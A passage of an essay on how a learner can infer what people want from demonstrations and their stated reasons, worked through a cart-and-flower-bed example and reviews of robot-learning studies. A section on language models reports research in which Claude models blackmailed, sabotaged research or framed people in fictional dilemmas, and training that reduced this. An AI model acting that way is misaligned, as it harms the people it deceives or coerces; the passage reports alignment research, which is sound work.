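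A confession such as "I wanted them flat" would keep its full weight as evidence if rote speakers never use it, because the 0.3 chance of rote speech would reduce its probability by the same proportion for every attitude and cancel out. The learner should therefore discount convenient, all-purpose reasons more than unusual ones from the same person.

A sentence is also evidence about the speaker. Hearing "I was in a hurry" raises the chance that this driver speaks by rote from 0.30 to 0.36, because rote speakers use the phrase more often than the average sincere driver. People seem to revise their views of speakers in this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people update their trust in a source along with their belief in what it reports, and their results support a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

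When the same person gives several reasons, the correct calculation discounts them together, because one driver either speaks by rote throughout or not at all. Suppose a rote speaker, who wants to seem considerate, would also say the line about the 10-second detour with probability 0.6 regardless of the truth. Discounting the two sentences together gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.43, and the learner would take a detour of up to 5 seconds. Discounting each sentence separately gives 0.09, 0.45 and 0.46, and a detour of up to 7 seconds. That overestimates how much the driver adds by repeating a considerate remark in different words.

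### Drivers who were not paying attention

So far every driver has seen the flowers. In the model of Merker and colleagues, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(sum over features of attention × weight × amount of the feature)

For the flower bed, this makes d equal to 3 + a × w, where w is the value of a crushed bed and a is the attention the driver paid to it. The driver gives full attention to time. If a = 1, the crossing probabilities are again 0.993, 0.953 and 0.731. If a = 0, d is 3 for all three drivers, so each crosses with probability 0.953, and the learner's probabilities stay at one third each however many times it watches.

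A driver whose weight on the damage is −2 but who gives it half attention drives exactly like one whose weight is −1 and who gives it full attention. Attention can't be negative in this model, so the product of attention and weight shows whether the person likes or dislikes the effect when it is clearly above or below zero, but not when it is near zero.

A learner that gives each driver an even chance of having overlooked the bed learns even less from the crossing, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. If a driver who never saw the flowers is as likely to say "I was in a hurry" as an indifferent one, the learner can't tell the two apart from either the crossing or the bare reason. If it instead treats oversight as a fourth possibility, equally likely at first, it ends up with 0.38 each for indifference and oversight, 0.18 for the tolerated cost and 0.05 for the goal.

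Merker and colleagues look for signs of inattention by measuring how much a feature varies from one demonstration to the next. Someone who is keeping a cup away from a laptop will hold the distance fairly steady, while someone who isn't will let it vary. To judge how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't care about each feature. But the distance also varies when a person is indifferent to the laptop, so the robot can use variation only to decide which features to ask about.

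Once the robot has named a feature, their model assigns high attention to that feature in the next demonstrations. The model therefore resolves the ambiguity by assuming that people attend to a feature somebody has just pointed out. That seems reasonable for a laptop on a table, and it also suggests a use for questions about reasons. If a question makes a driver think about the flowers for the first time, the answer may not be a reliable report of what the driver intended yesterday. But the learner mainly needs the weight to give the flowers in the next garden, and that requires the opinion of someone who has noticed them.

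Economists have met the same ambiguity in choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between options differing in price and other attributes. A common method divides respondents into a group that gives an attribute zero weight and a group whose weight the analyst estimates, then treats everyone in the zero group as having ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that this method can count people who care only a little about an attribute as ignoring it. When they also allowed for ordinary differences in taste, the apparent share of people ignoring an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

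Asking people for their reasons helps here. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked respondents who said they had ignored an attribute why they had ignored it. The answers led them to reject the standard practice of treating an ignored attribute as having no effect on the choice. A learner told "I wasn't thinking about the flowers" should likewise leave the flowers' weight undecided rather than set it to zero.

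### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

All these calculations assume that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't establish even this. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

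The flower bed gives a less trivial example. A driver who values the saved time at 3 and the crushed bed at −2 crosses with probability 0.731. A second driver has the opposite tastes, −3 and +2, and β = −1, so they tend to pick whatever is worse by their own standards. The two minus signs cancel, and this driver also crosses with probability 0.731. The match holds for every bed and every length of detour, so no experiment on their driving can tell which of them dislikes crushing flowers and which likes it.

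This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can reduce the usual ambiguity by watching a competent person in enough different environments, but here the observer doesn't know whether the demonstrator is competent.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help rule out the perverse driver, however far-fetched that explanation seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a sensible pair into its perverse twin takes only two minus signs, so the twin is about as simple.

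Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Every complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two add only a short, fixed amount to that.

A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person's wants and mistakes would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part of their case informally and call it a conjecture. They also concede that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest,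 so the result holds only for languages not designed this way.

A machine can still predict what people will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that discusses the paper, explains that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make all the same predictions. Either theory will do if prediction is the only aim. The choice matters for a machine that acts on someone's preferences, because it would go round the next bed for one of our two drivers and flatten it for the other.

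Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs, not derivable from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions*, imagines three buyers who each raise or lower their offer for the same product. The first has just heard an irrelevant number, the second has been insulted or complimented by the seller, and the third has been insulted or complimented in front of the whole world. The post calls the first buyer biased, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. The change in the offer could be identical in all three cases, so these verdicts can't come from the offers.

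### Whether asking supplies what behaviour lacks

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where asking for a reason looks like the obvious solution. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls, which fits two opposite aims. She may want the money and trust the odds, so she thinks she will win. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and trust his confidence, so she thinks she will lose.

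The theorem also applies to what Alice says, because speaking is an action too. If she says "I thought I'd win", we would take her to want the money, but some planner connects the wish to lose with both her call and that sentence, for instance one that has her hide her feelings. In the flower-bed calculation, we implicitly made the corresponding choice when we set the figures 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. If we swap the figures for the driver who wanted the damage and the one who disliked it, the same words, "I was in a hurry", lead to 0.37, 0.57 and 0.05 instead of 0.08, 0.62 and 0.30.

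Using a self-report as evidence therefore requires an assumption, roughly that people's words tend to match what they want. *Normative assumptions* considers a narrow version, that people are accurate when they express regret, and then considers relying on human statements in general. But people lie and fool themselves. Training the learner to spot this would require statements that somebody has labelled as true or false, and those labels are also human statements. If other people do the labelling, the labels will reflect their biases instead of the speaker's.

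Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. A learner that deferred to the person's own account would have to choose which version to use.

Still, the assumption about words seems easier to test than the one about choices. If we grant that people mostly choose what they want, we can check what they say against what they do. If a driver says they would accept a 10-second detour, we can build one and see whether they take it. Enough tests like this would replace guesses such as 0.1 and 0.8 with measured rates. We can't test the assumption about choices this way, because the perverse driver would pass too. But most people will grant that assumption without much argument, and they can then treat the reliability of stated reasons as an empirical question.

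### Reading silence about the flowers

Read literally, "I was in a hurry" fits all three drivers, so the learner should keep the probabilities it had after the drive (0.37, 0.36 and 0.27). All the evidence the sentence added earlier came from what the driver left out. The omission counted against the goal because a driver with that goal would supposedly have mentioned it, and slightly against dislike because a driver who hated the damage would sometimes have said so.

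To read a sentence pragmatically is to ask why the speaker chose these words over others. In their work on instructions and descriptions, Sumers and colleagues build on a standard three-step model of this. First, an imaginary literal listener rules out only what a sentence contradicts. Second, a speaker favours sentences that would lead this listener to the truth. Third, the pragmatic listener infers from the sentence what such a speaker probably meant.

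A driver who hated the damage could say either "I was in a hurry" or "I was in a hurry, and I hated doing it". If the literal listener starts out evenly split between indifference and dislike, it gives dislike a probability of 1/2 after the short sentence and 1 after the long one. If the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability it gives the truth, a driver who hated the damage uses the short one a third of the time. An indifferent driver always uses the short one, because the long one would be false. The pragmatic listener therefore concludes that the short sentence is three times as likely to come from indifference as from dislike.

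That factor depends heavily on how hard the listener thinks speakers try to be informative. If speakers choose in proportion to the cube of the probability (β = 3), the factor becomes nine. The table shows how the main example changes as the probability that the driver who disliked the damage says "I was in a hurry" varies, while the indifferent driver's probability of saying it stays at 0.8.

| How often a driver who disliked the damage would say only "I was in a hurry" | Goal | Indifferent | Tolerated cost | Longest detour the learner would take |
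|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as often as an indifferent driver) | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 7 seconds |
| 0.5 (the original guess) | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 4 seconds |
| 0.27 (a third as often as an indifferent driver) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 2 seconds |

All three learners watched the same drive and heard the same sentence, but if the next detour takes 5 seconds, the learner in the top row drives around the bed and the other two drive over it.

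Sumers and colleagues warn in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions. For example, a pragmatic listener that overestimates how far ahead the speaker is thinking generalises too far and does worse than a literal listener. A driver who is asked about yesterday's crossing may well be thinking only of yesterday, in which case the listener would be wrong to treat "I was in a hurry" as a policy for every garden in town.

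Some learners are built to treat a teacher's silence about a feature as evidence that it doesn't matter. One of the models that Sumers and colleagues tested in the game with coloured shapes is designed on the assumption that teachers mention what matters, so after each message it shrinks the weights of all the features the teacher left out. Applied to the driver's explanation, this rule would make the learner steadily more confident that flowers don't matter.

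Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also read silence pragmatically but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function that leads a robot to seek a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she expects the robot to work. If the robot later encounters lava and takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

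Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that Alice chose a reward function likely to produce good behaviour in the places she had in mind. The same reward function would have worked equally well there whether she hates lava or doesn't care about it, so her silence about lava isn't evidence either way. In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in those places under her reward function, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it. The robot remains uncertain about lava and, if it also plans cautiously, avoids it.

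The two approaches differ because they rest on different assumptions about the speaker. Silence is evidence of indifference only if the speaker was aware of the thing and had some reason to mention it. A driver explaining a crossing to the owner of the flowers meets both conditions, so failing to express regret would be strong evidence of indifference. The same driver talking to a machine about delivery times may see no reason to mention flowers. In neither case will the driver have said anything about the hedgehog that turns up in the next garden, so on that subject the learner should treat the driver as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice.

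A learner does better to ask than to interpret when it can. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found, in simulations with a small artificial vocabulary, that learners always benefited from more explicit, literal language, whether or not they could reason about the speaker. In the flower bed example, the learner would respond to "I was in a hurry" by asking "Did you see the flowers?" and "How much longer would you have driven to spare them?"

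## Experiments in which the learner is given a correct reason

The flower-bed calculations relied on guesses about how often each kind of driver would say "I was in a hurry". Some experiments need no such guesses because the researchers write the explanations from the right answer or have an expert supply them. The results therefore show only how much a correct reason helps the learner.

### Causal confusion

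Imitation learning copies a demonstrator's actions directly, without first inferring a reward function. A robot that learns this way can respond to the wrong thing. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup. If the cup is always 10 centimetres to the right of a bowl, the arm can copy every demonstration perfectly by finding the bowl and reaching 10 centimetres to its right. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the robot relies on something that merely accompanied what the demonstrator was responding to.

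"Go to the cup", "go to the right of the bowl" and any average of the two produce identical movements as long as the bowl stays where it is, so more demonstrations of the same kind don't help the learner tell them apart. If the bowl is then moved 30 centimetres, a learner following the second rule misses the cup by 30 centimetres, and one following an equal average of the two misses it by 15.

A demonstrator who says "I'm reaching for the cup" tells the robot which object they are responding to. This problem is easier than the one in the flower bed because the robot doesn't also have to find out whether the person liked what happened to the object.

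### When the explanation picks the feature

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) found in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* that the explanation alone determined which of several features a learner relied on. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each agent moved around a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of these. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

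Agents that trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, which was the easiest feature to learn. Other agents each received explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In the test, they followed the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. The training task and its rewards were the same for every group.

The agents learned to predict the explanations as an extra output alongside their choice of action, rather than reading them as instructions. To predict a sentence about shape, an agent has to keep track of shape internally, and the same internal record guides its actions. When Lampinen and colleagues supplied explanations as an input instead, the agents did not benefit. Explanations that described objects in the room but ignored what the agent was doing helped much less than explanations of its own behaviour, and explanations that belonged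 to other rooms didn't help at all. So the agents benefited from what the sentences said and how it related to their actions, not just from having more to predict.

In another experiment, explanations helped agents learn to run their own tests. Only one feature earned rewards in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which, using a "magic wand" that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. In a fourth trial, worth ten times as much, it had to choose an object by that feature. Agents trained with explanations learned to experiment and succeeded, while agents trained without them failed to learn the task.

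These agents learned under very different conditions from a machine listening to a driver. Nobody demonstrated anything to them, and a program generated the explanations, which were about the agents' own choices. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tulli and colleagues, in a simpler setting, that found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the explanations in that study didn't relate to the abstract structure of the task.

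The result on colour, shape and texture is also worrying. All three features predicted the reward perfectly in training, so the agent's experience supported each explanation equally. If the teacher had cared about shape but talked about colour, the agent would presumably have learned to follow colour just as firmly.

### Narrated demonstrations

Dai and colleagues ask the demonstrator for the missing information. Before demonstrating, the person sticks markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. While guiding the robot, they say what they are doing or looking at, for example "pick up the cup". Software then finds the marked and mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns to act from these edited images and to work out where the markers were. Afterwards, a second network learns to extract the same information from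 the full images, so the robot can work without markers or narration.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The block was on the left or right of the table in training but could be anywhere in the test. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the centre, while robots trained with other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller in positions familiar from training, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the other methods more than 50%. The explanation gave the robot a lot of help, because the simulator identified the block as the relevant object and also supplied its exact position and orientation.

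Dai and colleagues then had an expert teach a real robot four kitchen tasks in deliberately misleading surroundings. In one, the robot had to stir the contents of a pan if they were vegetables and scoop them out if they were meat. During teaching, a can of tomatoes always stood nearby when the pan held vegetables, and a bottle of sauce when it held meat. These pairings no longer held in the test. CIVIL succeeded more often than both methods it was compared with in all four tasks.

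The robot using one of those methods also received images of the relevant objects, yet it succeeded less than 15% of the time. Dai and colleagues suggest that the unedited image, which the robot also received, still distracted it, and that its software lost track of objects once the gripper touched them. Correct information about what matters is evidently not enough if the learner can't use it properly.

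They also tested whether markers and narration were worth the time they took. Ten university students each taught the robot to place a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on ordinary demonstrations and five minutes on demonstrations with markers and narration. They averaged about 11 ordinary demonstrations or 9 explained ones. The researchers then trained one robot on seven minutes of ordinary demonstrations and another on seven minutes of explained ones, both pooled across students. The second robot brought the cup to the machine more than 77% of the time, against about 40% for the first, although it had seen 13 demonstrations instead of 15.

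Two extra demonstrations therefore helped much less than knowing which objects mattered. But eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before, and the researchers had told all of them to put markers on objects of interest. Software also matched what they said to a prepared list of objects, so "black Keurig" counted as the coffee maker. The study shows that people can point out the relevant objects in a simple task when asked, but not that they can give a full account of their reasons.

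Pointing out the relevant objects also reduces the number of features the robot has to learn about. In the kind of regression Dai and colleagues analyse, the expected squared error in the weights is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations. A robot with ten times as many features would therefore need about ten times as many demonstrations to keep the same total error. That is still a good reason to reduce the number of features, but their derivation doesn't establish their claim that the demonstrations needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

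The markers and narration in CIVIL amount to a report of what the person attended to, though CIVIL treats them as the "why" of an action. A marker on the flower bed would show a learner that the driver had noticed the flowers, which a recording of the drive can't show, but not whether the driver wanted to crush them or hated doing it. CIVIL would edit out of the image anything the driver didn't mark or mention, assuming it was probably irrelevant.

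### From a sentence to a mask

In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues use a similar idea to learn rewards instead of actions. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The scene is described by 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the other objects. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a command and a description of these numbers and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), producing a list that Hwang and colleagues call a mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", the relevant numbers are the positions of the hand and the laptop.

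The obvious way to use a mask is to delete the irrelevant numbers before calculating the reward. But if GPT-4o makes a mistake, the learner then loses something it needs. Hwang and colleagues keep all 19 numbers and train the reward function not to respond to the irrelevant ones. During training, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to an irrelevant number, recalculates the reward and penalises any change. The learner minimises

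misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

where λ sets how much the mask counts relative to the demonstrations. If the demonstrations strongly suggest that a number matters after all, they can outweigh a mistaken mask.

In the simulations, a user could want, avoid or ignore each of five features: the mug's distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which the user ignores all five. The researchers scored a learned reward function by how often it gave the higher reward to the better of two paths.

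A version that received the same commands but had no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Both versions had the commands, so this figure measures the benefit of treating the explanation as a statement of what matters, instead of as one more input from which the learner has to work out what matters. It doesn't measure the benefit of hearing an explanation over hearing none. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty still worked well with GPT-4o's masks.

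Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, which two experts moved by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For preferences that the system had not trained on, the researchers measured how far its chosen paths fell short of the best available path. This shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. The experts' movements were presumably imperfect, but their reasons couldn't be wrong in the usual way, because they were acting out preferences that the researchers already knew.

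### Clarifying vague commands

People often leave out part of a command, so Hwang and colleagues tested two kinds of omission. Some commands lacked an object ("Stay close") and others contained only the object ("Table"). A second language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and used the difference to complete the command. For example, if the robot's path stayed further from the table than the shortest path did, GPT-5 completed "Stay away" as "Stay away from the table".

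The completed commands were correct 76.4% of the time. GPT-5 could offer more than one version of a command, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if any version was right, but it offered only 1.12 versions on average. They then trained the reward functions on the most accurate of five rounds of answers, which probably makes the later results look slightly better than they would with a typical round.

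Clarifying a command also improved the mask. In the table, precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask included, and F1 combines the two.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

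Hwang and colleagues say that clarification improved all three scores, but recall fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Low recall leads the learner to train itself to ignore something the person cares about, whereas low precision leaves it free to respond to things that don't matter, an error the demonstrations may correct. GPT-4o's masks included everything relevant when the command was clear and complete, so the larger risk comes from what the speaker leaves out.

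### What a mask can't express

A mask marks a feature as relevant but doesn't record whether the person wants more or less of it. The learner has to infer the direction from the demonstrations and from the wording of the command, which the reward function also receives. This worked in the tests of vague commands, where each simulated user cared about only one feature, so a user who moved the mug towards the laptop always wanted it there.

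In everyday life, a person might pass close to the laptop only to keep hot coffee away from somebody's face. If they then said "Laptop", GPT-5's instructions would lead it to conclude "Stay close to the laptop", because the path runs closer to the laptop than the shortest path does. The learner would record as a goal a drawback that the person was only tolerating. Such cases couldn't arise in these tests, because each user cared about only one thing and so had no trade-offs to make.

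There is a further problem with costs that the speaker doesn't mention. What follows is an inference from the formula, and Hwang and colleagues don't report it as a result. Suppose the cart driver says "I was in a hurry" and GPT-4o marks time as relevant and flowers as irrelevant. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum, and that a single number records whether the bed is crushed. The random change to that number averages 0.5, so the reward changes on average by half the size of the flower weight. In their simulations λ was 10, which would make the penalty

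10 × 0.5 × |flower weight| = 5 × |flower weight|

This is smallest when the weight is zero, and only the demonstrations can move the weight away from zero. One crossing barely moves it, so the learner concludes that the driver is indifferent to the flowers and drops the possibility that the driver hated crushing them. The Bayesian learner that heard the same sentence would take a detour of up to 4 seconds, but this learner wouldn't take any.

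The flower weight can stay at zero even when the driver's behaviour is clear evidence against it. Suppose the driver goes round the bed, giving up time worth 3 units, and again doesn't mention flowers. A learner with a flower weight of zero would have expected a crossing with probability 0.953, so a negative weight would explain the drive better. But near zero, each such drive improves the fit by only about 0.953 for every unit the weight falls, while the penalty rises by 5. If the learner adds up the misfit over all drives and averages the penalty, as the formula is written, the weight moves only after the driver has gone round six times. If the learner averages both, the weight never moves, however many drives there are.

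The real system uses a neural network and learns from many users at once, so these figures wouldn't apply to it, though the penalty would still push in the same direction. The penalty did no harm in the simulations because the features that the correct masks left out had zero weight. With a real speaker, it would be safer to penalize only features the person had explicitly dismissed, as in "never mind the flowers". That would probably lose much of the saving in demonstrations, since people seldom list everything they don't care about.

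### Letting a language model supply the reason

A learner can also get an explanation without asking the demonstrator. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) present ALGAE, a method that uses a language model to guess what the demonstrator cared about.

Suppose a person shows a robot how to water a plant, but the robot's list of features doesn't include the height of its hand above the pot. The robot first works out the best path according to its current reward function. GPT-4o compares this path with the person's, proposes the one feature that most likely explains the difference, such as the hand's height, and writes code to measure that feature. Inverse reinforcement learning then gives the feature a weight, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the person's.

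Peng and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In small simulated mazes, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1. With a simulated arm that had to keep a mug away from a laptop, it scored 0.90 when the destination changed, while a language model that proposed both the features and the weights scored 0.63. When the arm had to stay away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model alone scored 0.67, so ALGAE's advantage wasn't universal, although Peng and colleagues describe it as universal.

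The tests also let ALGAE decide when to stop looking for features by comparing the two paths using the true features. A robot in somebody's house wouldn't know these, and its user couldn't provide them. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

They acknowledge that the method works only if the language model's predictions match what the person wants. If asked why someone drove a cart across a flower bed, a language model would most likely answer that it was quicker. This is a good guess about drivers in general, but a driver with a secret grudge would give the same answer. The model's only information about this driver is the recording, so all it can add is general information about people. It therefore supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argued no amount of behaviour could provide.

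That knowledge may be most useful for noticing what a demonstrator left out. Someone explaining a crossing might not think to mention flowers, but a language model would have learned that people often mind crushing them. It could then prompt the learner to ask about the flowers, whereas Masked IRL would push their weight towards zero.

### Language models that learn from examples with reasons

Companies also train language models on examples of good behaviour, and these examples too can fit more than one lesson. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to stop their model Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of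 the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a temptation much like the one in the test and didn't give in. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant more often discussed its ethics and values instead of ignoring the unethical option. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

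One explanation is that a refusal without a stated reason is ambiguous. An assistant that reads a compromising email and carries on with its work might be refusing to blackmail anyone, or it might not have noticed the opportunity. If it explains why it won't use the email, the learner can rule out the second possibility.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, though. Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses instead of adding reasons to the old ones, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since results were similar when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts.

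The researchers got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user asked the assistant for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced. The assistant never had to resist temptation itself, so the model couldn't have succeeded just by copying an action. In the last step of preparing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The unrevised answers presumably also contained some reasons, which would mean that the quality of the reasons matters and not just their presence. But the rewriting may also have improved the advice.

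These reasons are "correct" in a different sense from the driver's. The assistant's explanation leaves out the instructions that helped produce the responses and that the researchers later removed. This omission is acceptable when the aim is to teach a model good reasons, because success depends on whether the model goes on to act on them. But a learner trying to find out what a driver wanted needs the reason that actually produced the drive.

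Some of this training uses documents about values, with no examples of the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. They report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. It tested the effect of training a model on documents that portray AI as either aligned (behaving as its developers intend) or misaligned. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model was trained on. The two findings don't directly contradict each other,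 because the documents, models and later training differed, but they suggest that a model can lose what it learned from an explanation.

It is also hard to compare documents with conversations fairly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents that favour animal welfare with questions and answers of similar content. The model given documents trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model given questions and answers trained only on the answers, about 0.19 million tokens. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the first having 27 times as much material. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found that training on conversations was effective even for situations unlike those in the training data.

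The experiment with coloured shapes is still the cleaner demonstration that the same training can generalise differently under different explanations. A comparable test for language models would keep the wording of every action the same and change only the reason. One model might learn from an assistant that refuses to blackmail an engineer "because it would be wrong", and another from an assistant that refuses "because I would be caught". Researchers could then test whether each model still refuses when nobody would find out.

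## Experiments with human teachers

Some researchers have let ordinary people choose their own words, and these people are vague, forget things and sometimes lose patience. These experiments show how much a learner can recover from what people say. But in nearly all of them, the researchers decided what the people were supposed to want.

### Teaching by chat

In Sumers and colleagues' coloured-shapes game, the learner had eight seconds on each of ten levels to steer a robot to a corner of the screen and collect objects there. Each object had a value between −10 and 10 points that only the teacher could see. Colour showed whether an object was good or bad and shape showed by how much, but the code differed between pairs, so one teacher would prefer pink squares and another blue circles. After each level, the teacher could send any number of chat messages.

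The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued", and to switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Corrections such as "Top left would have been better" were rare, probably because it is easier to say which objects are good than to spell out the best route. Some teachers misunderstood the task, and some grew frustrated with learners who ignored them. Sumers and colleagues kept these teachers' messages in the data.

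Their method splits each message into a sentiment and the features it concerns. A standard program scores the sentiment, giving "Keep it up excellent" +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" −16. The method then looks for weights that would explain the score:

sentiment = (share of feature 1 × weight 1) + (share of feature 2 × weight 2) + … + noise

The shares add up to 1. This is linear regression, except that the learner starts by guessing that every weight is zero and revises its guesses after each message.

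"The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13 and concerns a single feature. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues used, it moves the weight on light-blue squares from 0 to about 12.7. If the learner has collected three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", ¾ of the praise goes to the squares and ¼ to the circle. The weight on pink squares then rises to 19.8 and the weight on yellow circles to 6.6, though the teacher may have been delighted with the squares and only tolerated the circle. Praise for a whole course of action, like a demonstration, doesn't show which of the effects were welcome, whereas a description names the feature.

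Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The "literal" learner uses the method just described. The "pragmatic" learner also treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as approval, and lowers the weights of everything the teacher didn't mention. The third is a small neural network, trained on 388 episodes from the human pairs, that predicts the weights directly from the message and the objects collected. Another 148 people then each taught one of these learners live.

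The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score. In the last column, each learner received only descriptions, drawn at random from all the teachers in the original game, and then played 100 new levels.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
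| Human | – | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner scored almost as high as the human learners, who had more information because they had also seen their running score. It outscored the literal learner by about 8 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 13), and the gap was largest for descriptions. Sumers and colleagues tested the pragmatic learner's two rules together, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from the rule about silence and how much from treating a bare mention as approval.

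Learners also improved faster over the ten levels with live teachers than with replayed messages, presumably because live teachers could respond to the learners' mistakes. A driver who explains yesterday's crossing once and never sees what the machine does next can't correct its mistakes.

### Advice for a listener who will be alone

People adjust what they say to how much the listener will have to work out alone. In the human part of the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 99 people acted as foraging guides and chose 2,772 messages from menus. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see, followed by zero, one or three patches that nobody could see yet. The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when other patches would follow. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both kinds of message.

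A listener can exploit this habit by inferring from each message both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was probably thinking. A listener that did this earned an average of 0.94 points in unseen patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages literally. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of future patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. So a machine may need to interpret "I was in a hurry" differently when the driver knows that the machine will be making deliveries alone next week.

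The guides were also more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's success should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The guides regularly chose the true value even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. This mildly eases the worry that the driver might overstate a dislike of crushed flowers to make the machine careful. However, the guides could see the true values and had nothing to hide.

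### Treating mentions as evidence of what matters

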